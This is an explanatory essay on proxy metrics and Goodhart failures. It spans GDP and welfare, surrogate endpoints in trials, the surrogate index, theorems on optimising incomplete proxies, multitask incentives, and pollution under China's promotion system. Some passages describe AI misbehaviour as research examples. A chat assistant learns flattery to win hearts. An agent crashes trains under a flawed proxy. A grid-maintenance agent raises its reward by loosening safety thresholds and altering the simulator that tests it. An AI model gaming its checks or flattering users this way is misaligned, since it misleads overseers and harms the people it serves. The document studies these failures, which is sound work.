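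Both figures can be large because correlation compares the errors with the total spread of the data, which is very large here. GDP per head in the United States is 77 times Malawi's. The standard deviation of log welfare is 1.51. With a correlation of 0.98, the part that a straight line through log GDP doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 1.51 × √(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.30, which corresponds to an error of 35% upwards or 26% downwards.

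Such errors matter less for ranking countries than for judging policies. The 13 countries form 78 pairs, and GDP puts every pair except Russia and Mexico in the same order as welfare does. GDP is therefore a very good guide to which of two countries is better off when they are far apart. But a government's choices usually move one country by only a few per cent, and the errors can be larger than that. If the French worked American hours, for instance, their GDP would rise, but they would lose much of the leisure that helps to bring their welfare close to America's.

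Changes over time are a better test for policy, but there is less evidence on them. Jones and Klenow find a correlation of 0.97 between growth in income and growth in welfare, but across only nine countries. Without Russia, which they observe during its rapid growth from 1998 to 2007, the correlation in their figures falls to 0.87. Indonesia's income grew by 0.4% a year between 1993 and 2006, while its welfare grew by 2.7% a year.

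Some of the correlation also arises because consumption is a component of λ and makes up most of GDP, much as income is one of the three dimensions of the HDI. Jones and Klenow's measure leaves out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment, any of which could widen the gaps. *Air quality in welfare accounting*, a follow-up to *Beyond GDP?*, reports that omitting the environment can substantially overstate or understate a country's relative welfare. The gaps persisted when Jones and Klenow varied the value of a life, the form of the utility function and other choices, with the median staying between about 30% and 45%.

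### Is growth enough?

In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, Pritchett and Lewis (2022) argue that GDP is "empirically sufficient" and "empirically necessary" for the basics of material well-being, which include nutrition, sanitation, shelter and child survival. They mean that no country with a high GDP per head does badly on these basics, and that no country with a low one does well.

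The index of basics starts from 22 elements of the Legatum Prosperity Index, which covers health, education, living conditions and the natural environment. It keeps the 14 elements that correlate most strongly with the rest, which avoids choosing the basics by their relationship with GDP. The index has a correlation of about 0.9 with the values predicted for each country by a curve fitted to GDP per head.

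Pritchett and Lewis also test their result by building 100,000 indices, each from seven randomly chosen indicators with random weights, and looking for the one with the weakest relationship to GDP. They report that even that relationship is strong. This is a serious answer to the complaint that the weights in an index are arbitrary, because if every component rises with income, almost any weights will produce an index that does too.

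Some of the people Pritchett and Lewis are arguing with work on targeted programmes against poverty. Pritchett and Lewis quote a 2021 article from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, which called such programmes "equally important". They also quote Rohini Pande, the director of Yale's Economic Growth Center, who wrote that growth would not be enough to eradicate extreme poverty. In a reply to their paper, Corvalan accepts that growth and basic well-being go together but objects that GDP can't show how poverty varies within a population or which constraints hold people back most.

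Pritchett and Lewis have the stronger argument on national averages of basic goods. Corvalan's point still stands, because an official can't use GDP per head to decide which district needs a clinic. Some readers also overstate the correlation, as Persuasion's *Growth is all you need* does when it calls 0.9 "basically an identity". A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is 44% of the standard deviation across countries.

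The relationship also weakens as countries get richer. On a scale from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best, moving from the 5th to the 60th percentile of GDP per head is associated with a gain of 32 points in the median basic element. Moving from the 60th to the 95th adds only 8.7. For the eight elements that Pritchett and Lewis leave out of the basics, the corresponding figures are a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 2.5. According to Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development*, further gains in basics are close to zero from about $40,000 a head. GDP may therefore be a good proxy for basic welfare in poor countries such as Benin, but not in rich ones such as France.

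Pritchett (2024) himself calls the sufficiency of growth "a fact, but not a theorem". It has held for the particular ways in which countries have become rich so far. *National development delivers* (Pritchett 2022) traced nearly all the differences between countries on a broad index of social progress to a productive economy, a capable administration and a responsive state. If these tend to arrive together, comparing countries can't show what would happen to welfare under a government that raised GDP but neglected the other two.

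### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians faced this problem when they used early measurements, which they call surrogates, to judge treatments. In the 1980s, some of them defined a surrogate as a measurement sufficiently well correlated with the outcome of interest. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

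Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice stated his conditions for death rates over time, but the main two have a simpler form:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

Under the first condition, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had says nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture everything that the treatment does to the outcome. The second condition only requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. A correlation can support the second condition, but it has no bearing on the first. (Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment's various effects on the surrogate exactly cancel out in their effect on average risk.)

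Tumour shrinkage fails the first condition if a drug shrinks tumours but has side effects that can kill. Two patients whose tumours shrank equally then have different chances of survival, depending on which drug they took.

Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, hearts might be a fair surrogate for comparing a faster chat assistant with a slower one, but a bad surrogate for comparing warm goodbyes with useful questions.

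The first condition is hard to meet even with a well-understood disease. Prentice considers judging breast cancer screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women who don't meet it have hardly any risk of dying from the disease, yet narrow enough that screened and unscreened women who do meet it die at the same rate. Broadening the definition lowers the risk among the women it leaves out, but tends to create a difference in death rates between the screened and unscreened women it includes.

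It is also hard to check, because testing the first condition requires outcomes for people who received the treatment, and surrogates are meant to avoid waiting for those outcomes. Molenberghs (2002) adds that Prentice's working conditions match his definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead. A guide to writing trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

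### The surrogate paradox

When the first condition fails, a treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, even though people with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose the chat company randomly assigns 1,000 users to its old assistant and 1,000 to a new one. It records who has given at least one heart after a week, and who is doing well according to the survey after three months. The numbers are invented.

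| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a heart | 400 | 700 |
| … and doing well | 280 (70%) | 385 (55%) |
| Gave no heart | 600 | 300 |
| … and doing well | 300 (50%) | 105 (35%) |
| All users doing well | 580 (58%) | 490 (49%) |

The new assistant raises the share of users who give hearts from 40% to 70%. With either assistant, users who give hearts are 20 percentage points more likely to be doing well than users who don't. But the new assistant lowers the share of users doing well by 9 percentage points.

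An analyst who had only the old assistant's data and the new count of hearts would have forecast that 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of users would be doing well, a gain of six points. The forecast is wrong because the new assistant also does harm that hearts don't measure, perhaps by saying goodnight instead of suggesting a call to a sister. Among users with the same record of hearts, those with the new assistant are 15 points less likely to be doing well, so the overall share falls by nine points (6 − 15 = −9).

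Hidden common causes can mislead in another way. Cheerful people may press the heart button more often and do well for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Making the button bigger would then collect more hearts without making anyone more cheerful. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) identifies unmeasured common causes, together with missing outcome data, as the fundamental reason for the surrogate paradox.

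*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

- In each group, people with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- For every level of the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated people as of untreated people exceed it.
- Among people with the same surrogate, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

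The chat example meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

The second condition requires more than a higher average. Suppose nine of ten users sleep eight hours a night and the tenth sleeps five. A new assistant leads each of the nine to sleep half an hour more and the tenth to sleep two hours less. Average sleep rises by 15 minutes. But the extra half-hour does little for people who already sleep enough, and a person who sleeps three hours a night is likely to become ill. Average health can therefore fall even if health depends only on sleep and more sleep never hurts anyone. Prentice's first condition holds in this example, and the problem comes from judging the assistant by the average of the surrogate.

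An average can also hide harm to some people. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues worked out in 2021 how large a share of individuals a treatment could harm while their surrogate markers looked favourable.

### The surrogate index

A natural remedy is to combine several early outcomes according to how well they predict the later one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for researchers with two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their early outcomes. The other records early and late outcomes for people outside the experiment, but not whether they were treated.

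The researcher first uses the second dataset to estimate the surrogate index

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

where S is now a list of early outcomes and X is a list of characteristics from before the treatment, such as age. This is a forecast of the late outcome. The researcher then calculates the forecast for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the average for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

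Suppose smaller classes raise reading scores by 4 points and mathematics scores by 2. If past records link each reading point to a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each mathematics point to a rate 1 percentage point higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. These weights are predictions, so later data can show that they are wrong, unlike the HDI's weights, which rest on value judgements. A forecast that follows a curve rather than a straight line can also reflect that an extra hour of sleep matters more to someone who gets five hours than to someone who gets eight.

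The method needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's first condition holds for the whole list of early outcomes, given the characteristics.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early outcomes and characteristics have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets. Every combination that occurs in the experiment must also be possible in the other data.

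Using more surrogates makes the second assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks because, in past data on informative adverts, people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advert gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the website would reduce the error, since people who feel tricked tend to leave. But the two datasets can't be used to check whether any error remains, because the three assumptions together have no testable implications for those data.

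Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-term results they already knew. It was a trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, the trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

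The researchers set Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They estimated the surrogate index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The simple estimate in the table below assumes that the programme's average effect so far will last for the full nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Simple estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
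|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the surrogate index gave nearly the right answer, while the simple estimate was almost double the true effect. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, and records from the other counties showed how much early employment mattered in the long run. For quarterly earnings, the true effect was $249, the index gave $239 and the simple method gave $327.

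Because they had the full data, the researchers could also test the assumptions. With three quarters of early data, surrogacy failed: long-term employment was 2.4 points higher for people in the programme than for people in the control group with the same early record. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability, however, failed at six quarters. Employment was 1.1 points lower for Riverside residents than for people elsewhere with the same early record and characteristics, a gap three times its standard error. The estimate was still accurate because subtracting the control group from the treated group cancels any error that is the same for everyone.

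This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had nine years of results to compare with. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4.

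Athey and colleagues propose a library of surrogate indices that have already matched long-term results for particular kinds of programme. These indices might not be valid in other places. A writer on the World Bank's Development Impact blog doubts that Mexican records would reliably predict the long-term effects of job training in Guatemala.

### Training against the surrogate

The staff in Riverside could not have designed their programme to score well on a surrogate index, because nobody had built one yet. The chat company's assistant, by contrast, learns to do whatever raises predicted hearts. Athey and colleagues did not study this kind of training, but their clickbait example suggests which assumption would fail first.

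Unconfoundedness can still hold, because the company can still assign users at random to the old assistant or the new one. Surrogacy fails first, because some changes to the assistant earn hearts by helping people and others by flattering them, and both count the same in the score. Once the assistant has learned some flattery in training, a heart for the new assistant is weaker evidence that a user is doing well than a heart for the old one. In the invented trial, 70% of the users who gave the old assistant a heart were doing well, compared with only 55% of those who gave one to the new assistant.

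Comparability fails as a result. Past records still describe users of the old assistant correctly, but not the experiment as a whole, because hearts now mean something different for half the people in it. With more training, the two datasets can also stop overlapping as required. If the assistant gets some users to put a heart on nine out of ten replies, and no past user did that, the company has no record of how such people fare, and its forecast for them is an extrapolation.

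Adding more surrogates makes flattery less rewarding, since the assistant would have to raise all of them. But Prentice's criterion applies to particular treatments, and every round of training produces a new treatment. Even if hearts and retention together predicted the survey well for last month's assistant, they may not for this month's.

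## Why optimising the metric can lower the index

In the chat company's hypothetical trial, the count of hearts was a bad guide because the new assistant did harm that the hearts didn't measure. Optimising a metric can lower the index even without such a gap in the data. A government with a limited budget can lower its own index by raising income, even if it measures income without error, the index includes income, and the two rise together in every country it looks at.

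### Three scores and one budget

Suppose a government divides 1.5 points among scores for income (y), health (h) and education (e), each between 0 and 1, so y + h + e = 1.5. The index I is the geometric mean, (y · h · e)^(1/3), which is how UNDP combines the dimensions of the HDI. Officials pursue income alone, so M = y, and they split the rest equally between health and education.

| Income y (the metric) | Health and education, each | Index (geometric mean) | Arithmetic mean |
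|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.397 | 0.500 |

Raising income from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the index, because income starts as the lowest of the three components. Beyond 0.5, the officials are overoptimising. At y = 0.7, another 0.01 of income adds about 0.0023 to the index, but taking that 0.01 from health and education combined subtracts about 0.0040.

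The index falls slowly at first, by 0.005 between y = 0.5 and y = 0.6, compared with 0.036 between y = 0.9 and y = 1.0. An official who checked the index after the first step past the peak would see almost no change.

With an arithmetic mean, the index stays at 0.5 throughout, so a limited budget isn't enough to cause a loss when every score costs the same. The index must also reward balance. (If a point of income cost more of the budget than a point of health, even the arithmetic mean would fall.)

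Suppose many countries have different budgets and each divides its budget equally. A country with 0.9 points has 0.3 of everything and an index of 0.3, and a country with 2.4 points has 0.8 of everything and an index of 0.8. Income equals the index in every country, so their correlation is exactly 1. An analyst relying on this correlation would predict that the country with 1.5 points could raise its index to 0.7 by raising income to 0.7, but its index would fall to 0.482. The correlation comes from differences in the size of the budget, whereas the officials are changing how a fixed budget is divided. The close correlation between GDP per head and welfare across countries has the same limitation.

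### What happens to whatever the metric omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and relies on a robot to change them. The robot can stand for any optimiser, including a ministry. They assume that:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
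- A state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that also rises with every attribute. Lowering any attribute therefore frees resources.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The robot's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest feasible value.

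The government's case has three attributes, and the proxy depends on one of them. C is y + h + e − 1.5, and the floors are 0.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose that health were still above its floor at the end. The robot could lower health slightly and spend the freed resources on income. The proxy would rise, so the process would not have settled. The table above stops at y = 1.0 only because the scores are capped there. Without that cap, the government would end up with an income score of 1.5, nothing for health or education, and an index of 0.

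The proof doesn't depend on how much health contributes to welfare. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that people needn't value the metric for its own sake either, so the theorem also covers a metric that merely correlated with welfare before anyone optimised it. Hearts are such a metric. The chat assistant's budget is the length of a reply and the user's attention, so kind wishes leave less room for advice. If the theorem's assumptions held, training would reduce everything that doesn't earn hearts to the lowest level the assistant could reach.

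The index can stay well above zero even when an attribute is at its floor. Under the arithmetic mean, the government that spends nothing on health and education still has an index of 0.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for the conditions under which utility must fall.

Their second theorem concerns the set of states that cost no more than the budget and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. The set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend for ever in any direction. If it is compact for every u, then maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, the guarantee fails.

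Roughly, compactness means that continuing to exchange one attribute for another must eventually become either infeasible or not worthwhile. The arithmetic mean does not meet this condition, because without floors on the attributes, a government could keep exchanging health for income indefinitely without changing the index.

Diminishing returns make the condition more likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

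(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. They show that the set is compact if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if marginal costs stay above some positive minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, maximising it gives revenue and engagement about 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total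 of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, utility eventually drops below its starting level.

### How low is the floor?

Neth makes two objections to the second theorem. The first is that the theorem guarantees a loss only if a floor is low enough, and the floor may not be. Suppose that happiness x and beauty y both have a floor of 0, utility is x + y, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A planner who maximises only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. A society that began with 3 of each has lost 1.75 points of utility, but one that began with 2 of each has gained 0.25.

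The same fix could work for the government in the first example. If the law kept health and education at 0.4 or above, officials who started at y = 0.3 would have to stop at y = 0.7, and the index would rise from 0.476 to 0.482.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. On an index that runs from 0 to 1, every state is worth at least 0. Without floors, the feasible states are unbounded, so the set of feasible states worth at least u = 0 isn't compact. The second theorem therefore can't be applied to an index such as the HDI, but the first can, as long as spending less on one component frees resources for the others.

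Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, the first theorem implies that an optimiser that settles on a final state will leave people worse off than they are now. A geometric mean satisfies the condition whenever all three scores start above zero, because a zero for health makes the index zero. The arithmetic mean doesn't satisfy it, because a government that spends nothing on health can still match today's index of 0.5.

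Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it stipulates that the optimiser ends up in a bad state. But a planner can still ask a definite question about it, which is whether people would be worse off than today if they had as little health as possible, however rich they became. Most people would say yes about health, but perhaps not about the number of public statues.

Neth also distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which compares the outcome with the best feasible state, from actual proxy loss, which compares it with the starting point. For the society that began with 2 each of happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is 2.4 and the actual loss is −0.25, a gain of 0.25. Maximising the proxy was better than doing nothing, but it would still have been worth giving up as much as 2.4 points to find out and pursue what people really valued.

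All these results describe where the optimiser ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. A ministry that reorganises its budget once every five years might never get near the floor.

### A proxy that leaves nothing out

Maximising a metric that includes every component can still lower the index. Suppose the officials maximise 0.5y + 0.3h + 0.2e instead of income alone. With 1.5 points to allocate and each score capped at 1, they should give 1.0 to income, 0.5 to health and nothing to education. Compared with an equal split, this raises their metric from 0.50 to 0.65 but lowers the geometric mean to zero. Education gets nothing despite its weight of 0.2, because each point adds more to the metric when it goes to income or health.

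*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to cases like this. It defines a trade-off proxy as one that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at different rates than people would. An optimiser with such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which raising one attribute means lowering another.

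They call a proxy η-catastrophic if maximising it, with unlimited power and by any method, reduces the value to people to η or less. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both figures are highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

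Trade-off proxies offer some protection. An optimiser that reaches the frontier hasn't wasted anything, and it can reach the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, which the researchers call "not terribly natural". The theorem also establishes only that harmful proxies exist. Estimating how often developers would end up with one requires a probability distribution over proxies, which the model doesn't include.

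Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that match people's values in almost every state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that matches the first three values but assigns 1.0 to the collision leads the agent to crash the trains. When states are continuous, the researchers can always build such a proxy, no matter how rarely it is allowed to differ from people's values. They add a very narrow spike at the worst state, which a random check would almost never find but an optimiser searching for the highest value would. They acknowledge that the spike is artificial, but it shows why a high rate of agreement on sampled outcomes can't guarantee safety under strong optimisation.

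### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem in wages. Suppose a school pays a teacher a bonus for her pupils' test scores. An hour of practice tests now earns her money, so she gives up that money if she spends the hour discussing a novel or helping an unhappy child, even though those tasks are no harder than before.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models workers with several tasks. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when output measures are good and objective and workers respond strongly to incentives. When tasks compete for a worker's effort, a strong response to a bonus takes effort away from tasks that the employer can't measure well. The conclusion depends largely on this competition between tasks and on workers disliking risk.

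*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the worker's control. Distortion is how much it directs effort away from what the employer wants.

Distortion can be expressed as an angle. Let f be the list of how much a unit of effort on each task would add to the employer's goal, and g the same list for the measure. These lists are gradients, which can be drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. Suppose that effort a costs the worker ½|a|² and she earns b for each unit of the measure. She chooses a = b · g, so her effort points along g whatever the employer wants. If risk doesn't matter, the best choice of b produces a net gain of

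½ |f|² cos² θ

The employer gets the full benefit at an angle of 0° and a quarter of it at 60°. At 90°, the best bonus is zero.

For the government's budget, f is the gradient of the index and g is the gradient of income. The angle between them is 35° at y = 0.3, 55° at 0.5, 68° at 0.7 and 80° at 1.0. It never reaches 90°, because more income always raises the index if nothing else changes. But the budget is fixed at 1.5, so something else has to change. If we keep only the part of each gradient that leaves the total unchanged, the angle is 0° when y is below 0.5 and 180° when it is above. A metric can therefore point in the right direction at first and in exactly the wrong direction after enough optimisation, even though its definition hasn't changed. Work on when to stop reinforcement learning uses the same geometry.

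Distortion is also different from a lack of information. A school system may learn a great deal about its pupils from standardised tests and still be right to leave the scores out of teachers' pay.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy in four ways, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can happen at once.

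Regressional failure comes from noise. Let M = I + ε, where I and ε are independent and normally distributed and ε averages zero. Then the expected index, given a metric value of m, is

E[ I | M = m ] = μ + k · (m − μ), with k = σ_I² / (σ_I² + σ_ε²)

Here μ is the average index, σ_I² and σ_ε² are the variances of the index and the noise, and k is the slope of a regression of I on M. Suppose a ministry compares 200 village health programmes using a small survey. The true effects and the survey errors each have a standard deviation of 2 points, so k is 0.5. If the best programme scores 6 points above average, the ministry should expect its true effect to be 3 points above average.

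This failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact metric, is also the mildest. Because k is positive, choosing a programme with a higher score still raises the expected index, but by less than the score suggests. Normally distributed noise alone therefore can't make the index turn down as it does in the budget example. Noise with rare, enormous errors can cause a downturn, because the very highest scores then consist mostly of error and the expected index falls back towards the average.

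In an extremal failure, optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. A ministry in a hungry country might find that people who eat more are healthier, and adopt calories per head as its metric. If it keeps raising calories after everyone has enough to eat, the extra calories cause obesity. This kind of failure can happen because the ministry fitted a straight line to a relationship that was already curving, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. A larger sample of hungry people could help to reveal a curve, but would contain no sign of a process that hasn't yet begun.

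Causal failure happens when the planner's own action changes the relationship. Children in homes with many books tend to read well, partly because parents who love reading buy books and also read to their children. If the ministry posts fifty books to every home, the number of books will rise sharply, but reading may hardly improve. The budget example is also a causal failure. Across countries, income and the index rose together because larger budgets raised both. The officials raised income without enlarging the budget, so the cause of the correlation was missing.

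Adversarial failure requires someone else with other aims. If the ministry pays clinics for each visit, a doctor can turn one long appointment into three short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial failure can also happen when the ministry hasn't deliberately offered an incentive. A district that knows the ministry favours places with rising incomes could arrange for the survey to take place just after the harvest.

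### When maximising the metric does no harm

The theorems fail when their assumptions do, and in some of those cases maximising the metric is the right policy. This is true if the metric brings more welfare per unit of resources than anything else, at every level. Neth gives the example of a utility of x + 2y with a budget of x + y ≤ 5, where a planner who maximises y alone also maximises utility.

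Optimising the metric can also raise the index when some resources are unused. Suppose the government has 1.5 points but spends only 0.4 on each score, leaving 0.3 idle. Spending the idle points on income raises the index from 0.400 to 0.482 without lowering any other score. However, a metric that counts only income gives officials no reason to use idle points before they cut health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case, a robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. To get a better result, they have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. Once the idle resources run out, even an efficient robot starts to do this.

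Components that support each other protect the index for longer. Suppose officials can't buy income directly, and instead divide 1.5 points among investment x, health h and education e. Income is y = (x · h · e)^(1/3), and the index is still the geometric mean of y, h and e.

| Division of the budget | x | h and e, each | Income y | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of health and education | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.339 |
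| Highest income | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Highest index | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.420 | 0.571 |

A government that starts by neglecting health and education raises its index by almost half if it maximises income, because sick and unschooled people don't earn much. It still spends less on health and education than it should, but it doesn't drive either to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others, and here lower health also reduces what people can earn. This could partly explain why growth and basic welfare have gone together so closely in poor countries. The protection lasts only while income depends on people's health and education, and a government that can live off oil exports needs healthy workers much less.

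A weak optimiser may also do good where a strong one would do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies AI agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes, by whatever means. An agent that knows nothing about its environment achieves little but can't do much damage, whereas a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to suit it. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, a capable agent can raise its reward by loosening the safety thresholds and altering the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a code change accepted.

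They then estimate how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain for a very capable agent to be safe. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/p) · D_KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(q) )

V† is the value below which performance is called catastrophic, and q is slightly above the value that a capable agent gets from an arbitrary reward. Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v. The number p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If p is small, the agent needs a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

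The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This makes preferences far harder to convey than they are in practice, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the list could still need a huge number of groups.

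Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents restrained by a KL penalty, like the one developers use on chat assistants. They prove that however little information a reward is allowed to contain, there is some reward and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than an ignorant one, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are not in fact equally good. The proof doesn't show what level of pressure would suit the reward a developer already has.

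Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a small enough rise in the proxy always raises utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot is efficient. In the budget example, income has the highest sensitivity when y = 0.3. Officials who can move only 0.2 points raise the index from 0.476 to 0.500, but those who can move 0.7 lower it to 0.397. If the government starts at y = 0.5, even the smallest push on income lowers the index.

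## What happened when governments and simulated planners pursued one number

China's provincial governors had an incentive similar to that of the imaginary officials in the budget example. Central leaders decided whom to promote, and fast GDP growth improved a governor's chances. A governor could get some of that growth by letting power stations and factories burn more coal, and the smoke did not count against GDP.

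### Growth and pollution in China

All the governors faced the same metric, so there was no comparison group without it. Jia (2025), in *Pollution for promotion*, instead compared times when growth mattered more to a governor with times when it mattered less. Promotion depended on both growth and connections with key central officials, and Jia found that good growth figures helped governors with a connection more than those without one. Reshuffles at the centre could give a sitting governor a new connection, which let Jia compare the same governor before and after the change.

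The data cover 1993 to 2010. When a governor gained a connection, pollution in the province rose in both satellite measurements and official statistics. It rose proportionally more than GDP, so growth became dirtier. When low rainfall made hydropower less reliable, connected governors increased coal-fired generation more than others did. In effect, a new connection put more optimisation pressure on an unchanged metric.

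But a friend in Beijing might do more than improve a governor's chance of promotion. The friend might also help the province borrow or keep environmental inspectors away, and either could raise pollution even if the governor's ambitions stayed the same. Comparing governors with themselves rules out differences in character and ability as explanations, but it doesn't rule out these other effects of a connection.

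Evidence from the timing of leaders' terms doesn't have this weakness. Superiors often assess local leaders in the last year or two of a five-year term. A leader who wants to impress them can relax environmental enforcement, which lowers costs for local factories and attracts firms from elsewhere. *Environmental Political Business Cycles* reports that pollution rises in the years before a change of leader.

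Researchers also dispute how much economic performance decides promotions. Shih and co-authors argued in 2012 that political connections affect them. But if connections alone were enough, a governor who gained one could have stopped pursuing growth, and pollution should have fallen.

Both studies show that pollution, which the metric omitted, got worse as officials pursued the metric harder, as the theorem on omitted attributes would predict. But people in these provinces were also getting richer, and neither study combines pollution and income into an index. Whether people were worse off overall depends on how much clean air was worth to them.

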